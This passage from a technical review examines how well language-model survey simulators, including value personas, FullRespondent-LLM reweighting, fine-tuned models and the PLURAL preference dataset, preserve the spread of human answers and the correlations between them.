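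With GPT-6.1 Sol, the new personas did much better than the alternatives when the researchers calibrated only to overall percentages (a distance of 2.47 compared with 3.91). With calibration to party percentages, the personas did worse than simply telling the model that people hold mixed views (2.22 compared with 1.91). GPT-6.1 Sol applied each departure to every question on the topic, which made correlations within topics about twice as strong as in humans. Reporting correlations within and across topics separately would reveal this.

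Gemma's new personas, unlike Qwen's noisy ones, were too stable and switched sides only 0.4% of the time. All the evidence comes from US political surveys, where party is the main division. In other settings, a developer would need to know which differences between people to add.

### Writing personas from people's own answers

A developer with linked answers can put some of them into the persona. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) turned World Values Survey respondents' answers about values into short personas, then had 12 models use them to answer other questions from the survey. Across ten countries, these personas usually predicted national averages better than demographic ones, especially in countries such as Ghana that models tend to represent poorly.

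The answers still varied too little, so the team widened each persona's distribution of answers:

$$q_k \propto p_k^{1/T}\,e^{\beta r_k}$$

Here $r_k$ is the number of the answer on the scale and $T$ controls the spread. Raising $T$ alone tends to pull the average towards the middle of the scale, so the method sets $\beta$ to keep the average unchanged.

This widening corrects the spread of each answer but leaves the covariance between questions unchanged, because the persona averages stay the same. Suppose the simulated answers have half the human standard deviation and correlate at 0.6. Widening them to the human standard deviation multiplies the variance by four and lowers the correlation to 0.15, whatever the human correlation is. Abels and colleagues evaluated averages and variances but not correlations, so their results can't show whether the widening moved the correlations closer to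 the human ones or further away.

### Training on whole questionnaires

Training on linked answers can teach a model the relationships themselves. In the comparison by Huang and colleagues, a model that saw a person's earlier answers linked them much better than one that answered each question independently, but usually had worse marginal distributions. Their method, FullRespondent-LLM, combines the two models' strengths in three steps:

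1. A marginal model learns from single answers. It estimates how often people of a given country, gender and age band choose each answer to each question.
2. A respondent model learns from whole questionnaires, with the questions in random order. It then writes 16 complete questionnaires for each simulated person, using its own earlier answers as it goes.
3. A reweighting step makes some of these questionnaires more common and others rarer, until the percentages match the marginal model's estimates. It changes the weights as little as possible, and never edits an answer.

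In an invented example with two yes/no questions, the respondent model produces 50% yes answers on each, but the marginal model estimates that the rate should be 70%.

| | Respondent model | Weight | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 40% | 1.53 | 61% |
| Yes to the first only | 10% | 0.90 | 9% |
| Yes to the second only | 10% | 0.90 | 9% |
| No to both | 40% | 0.53 | 21% |

The correlation barely changes, from 0.60 to 0.57. If the developer had instead reached 70% by turning a random 40% of the "no" answers to each question into "yes", the correlation would have fallen to 0.26.

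Reweighting preserves the odds ratio, which is the product of the two matching cells divided by the product of the two mixed ones. Here it stays at 16. The correlation can still change when the percentages become lopsided, and would fall to 0.43 with a target of 90% yes on each question.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on the 21 questions of the Human Values Scale. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on nine questions about four values, using data from 28,268 people, then tested it on the 12 questions about the other six. The last two columns of the table use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions.

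| | Error in Cronbach's alpha | Error in single answers | Error in combinations of answers about one value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No survey training | 0.507 | 0.075 | 0.124 |
| Each question answered independently | 0.363 | 0.024 | 0.037 |
| Earlier answers shown, fixed order | 0.084 | 0.044 | 0.047 |
| FullRespondent-LLM | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.021 |
| Two samples of real people | 0.007 | 0.007 | below 0.001 |

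FullRespondent-LLM matched the independent model on single answers and did best on combinations of answers. The correlations between answers came from the respondent model, whose error in alpha was already 0.076 before reweighting. Reweighting lowered the error in combinations from 0.028 to about 0.022. On questions from the models' training, but in new countries, the error in alpha was only 0.028, so unfamiliar questions are harder for the models than unfamiliar populations.

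The method may not need a large survey. With training data from 1,000 people, the error in alpha was 0.066, compared with 0.406 for independent answers. These figures come from a smaller test group, so they don't show that less data works better. But they suggest that a model could learn a good deal about how answers are correlated from a pilot study of ordinary size.

The test provides less evidence about links between different values. Each of the six held-out values has only two questions, so alpha mostly measures whether answers to two statements about the same value agree. Across pairs of values, the error in combinations fell from 0.099 with independent answers to 0.059, but this measure also reflects the percentages. It can't show whether the simulated people who value power care less about benevolence, as Schwartz's circle predicts. Huang and colleagues also measured the error in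 the correlations between questions, but report only that results on this and several related measures were mixed. They didn't compare their method with a Gaussian copula, the obvious alternative for questions that people in other countries have already answered.

Reweighting can fail to remove over-correlation. If the respondent model produced 45/5/5/45 and the marginal model estimated 50% yes on each question, there would be nothing to adjust. If the marginal model's estimates are bad enough, reweighting makes the whole distribution worse. Reweighting also can't create people whom the respondent model never produced. With one candidate questionnaire per person, some percentages missed their targets by almost 20 points, compared with about 0.1 points with 16 candidates.

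A developer can check whether a pool of questionnaires is too narrow by looking at how far the final percentages fall short of the targets and how unequal the weights are. In the 16-candidate test, weighting reduced the pool's effective size to about 58% of the original. If that share were very low, a few questionnaires would represent most of the population.

### When training on surveys narrows the answers

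In other studies, models fine-tuned on survey answers lost much of the variation between people. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) tested models on 10,000 answers from 12 countries to six World Values Survey questions. The personas described each person's age, gender, religion, trust in others and position on two broad value dimensions.

The most accurate model was Tulu 3 70B after preference training on other questions from the survey. This training raised its accuracy from 49.7% to 57.9% but lowered its standard deviation from 64% to 50% of the human level. Its standard deviation was 70% to 87% of the human level in five Western countries but only 11% in Nigeria. Even if the correlations among its answers for Nigerians were right, the covariances would be only about 1% of the human ones.

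Narrowing the answers in this way can raise accuracy. Always giving the most common answer to each question in each country would score 63.2%, higher than any of the models, with no variation among people in the same country. Part of the loss occurs because, as discussed earlier, a best guess leaves out everything the persona doesn't predict. But Ziaei estimates that accurate guesses from these personas would keep about 31% of the human spread on average, so the model's answers for Nigeria varied even less than accurate guesses should.

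Much of the loss of spread happened before the survey training. The original Llama 3.1 70B, from which Tulu was built, produced more spread than people do, both in Western countries and elsewhere. The first stage of chatbot training halved that spread and created a gap between regions, leaving 81% of the human spread in Western countries and 43% elsewhere. On whether a man can be justified in beating his wife, the survey-trained model chose "never justifiable" for all 1,544 respondents, so the question's simulated correlations are undefined. The average human answer in Kenya was 3.44 on a ten-point scale where 1 means never.

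Raising the temperature to 1 changed only 3.7% of the answers and left the spread almost the same. Taking a random 5% of answers from a smaller model without survey training increased the spread more, from 51% to 62% overall and from 13% to 36% in Nigeria on held-out answers. But this also adds noise, because it assigns unusual answers to random people, which would tend to weaken any remaining correlations between answers.

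The training method seems to matter more than the use of survey data. In Ziaei's tests on a smaller Qwen model, training it to imitate people's answers reduced the spread from 73% to 68%, preference training reduced it to 62%, and reinforcement learning that rewarded common answers reduced it to 21%. Huang and colleagues also trained their models to imitate answers, but then sampled from the resulting probabilities instead of taking the most likely answer. Shi and Haupt's preference training on philosophers' answers also made answers less varied, and it hardly improved the pattern of correlations.

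Better marginal distributions don't imply better correlations either. In the World Values Survey test by Williams and colleagues, the fine-tuned model matched most groups' percentages better than persona prompts did, but it didn't match the human correlations any better. It was fine-tuned on Reddit posts, which didn't show it how the same person answers two survey questions. To teach a model covariance, a developer has to train it on multiple answers from each person and then test the correlations directly, because neither accuracy nor the percentages will show whether the model has learned them.

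### Adding some human preference labels

A developer collecting preference data can buy human labels for some comparisons and have a model label the rest. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition, a method for choosing which comparisons people should label. A small model predicts each person's choice in every comparison, and three larger models estimate how wrong each prediction is likely to be. The method then spends the budget on the comparisons where a human label should help most. It can give extra weight to people whose choices the small model predicts badly, and to any group the developer wants to prioritise.

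The team scored the trained model by the squared error of its predicted probabilities for each person's choices. With true labels for 20% of comparisons, the model closed 75% to 86% of the average gap between training on AI labels alone and training on true labels alone. The best competing method closed 50% to 59%. The method's lead over this competitor was only 0.3 to 0.5 points on a 100-point scale, which implies that the total gap was small, roughly one to two points.

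The "true" labels in this experiment were also synthetic, taken from the simulated users that Singh and colleagues created for FSPO. The result therefore shows how well the method recovers one simulator's preferences when another simulator fills the gaps. Ding and colleagues also tried their selection method on real answers to opinion surveys, but didn't train a model on them.

They didn't measure covariance, and their accuracy score can't replace that measurement because it scores each comparison separately. Having humans label 20% of comparisons also gives less information about correlations than it might seem to. If a developer spread the human labels at random, both labels would be human in only 4% of pairs of comparisons by the same person. In 64% of pairs, both would come from the model, and its over-correlation would remain.

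Targeting the labels could help more than this suggests. A model that over-correlates people's values makes its worst mistakes about people with mixed views, and a method that looks for mistakes might find them, but only if the larger models don't share the small model's stereotypes. The labels would also be a poor sample for estimating correlations, since the method picks them for being surprising. A developer could set aside part of the budget for a fixed set of comparisons that everyone labels, and use those to check the covariance structure.

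### Writing preferences from survey answers

PLURAL, the dataset by Agarwal and colleagues, starts from real people's linked survey answers instead. The first release covers 2,000 respondents, 100 from each of 20 countries. For each person and each of 41 groups of questions, a language model receives the person's demographics and answers. It then writes five situations in which someone might ask an AI for advice, each with one response that fits the person's answers and one that doesn't. A second prompt expands the responses. This produces about 500,000 preference comparisons.

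In one example, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike over safety, and the preferred response advises against it. The respondent's other comparisons come from their other survey answers, so the comparisons should preserve any unusual combination of views the respondent holds. A simulator that uses only demographics can't ensure this.

Some information gets lost because the prompt tells the model to "take sides" and argue strongly for the person's answer. Someone who leans slightly towards a position may therefore end up with much the same preferences as someone who holds it firmly. The model also sees the person's demographics and could add its own stereotypes. Agarwal and colleagues checked 50 comparisons by hand and found 98% were faithful to the survey answers.

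The larger checks concerned differences between people. A classifier could identify a respondent's country from the synthetic preferences 78% of the time, compared with 89% from the original answers. Within each country, the distribution of distances between respondents differed from the original by only about 5% of the average distance.

Comparing distances between people doesn't test covariance, because two populations can have exactly the same distances even if views on immigration correlate with views on tax in one and with views on religion in the other. Agarwal and colleagues also divided the distances in each dataset by their average, so the check would not detect a loss of variation that affected every country equally.

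Training then removed much of the variation that the dataset had kept. The team trained a separate version of Llama 3.1 8B for each of five countries and compared the models' cultural profiles with those in an independent study of managers. Training moved each model's profile closer to its country's, reducing the error by 16% to 28%. But the differences between the five models were only 18% as large as the differences between the real countries. Training the models to imitate the preferred responses, instead of using preference training, raised that figure to 30%. These results describe national averages, and a tester couldn't calculate correlations across people because each model represents a whole country rather than individuals.

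To test directly whether the links between opinions survive, a researcher could leave out some of the dataset's question groups and train a single model on the rest. The model would then choose as each of the 2,000 respondents on the omitted groups, and the researcher would compare its choices with the respondents' survey answers. With 100 people per country, each national correlation would typically be off by 0.1, but pooling all 20 countries after subtracting each country's averages would reduce that error to about 0.02.
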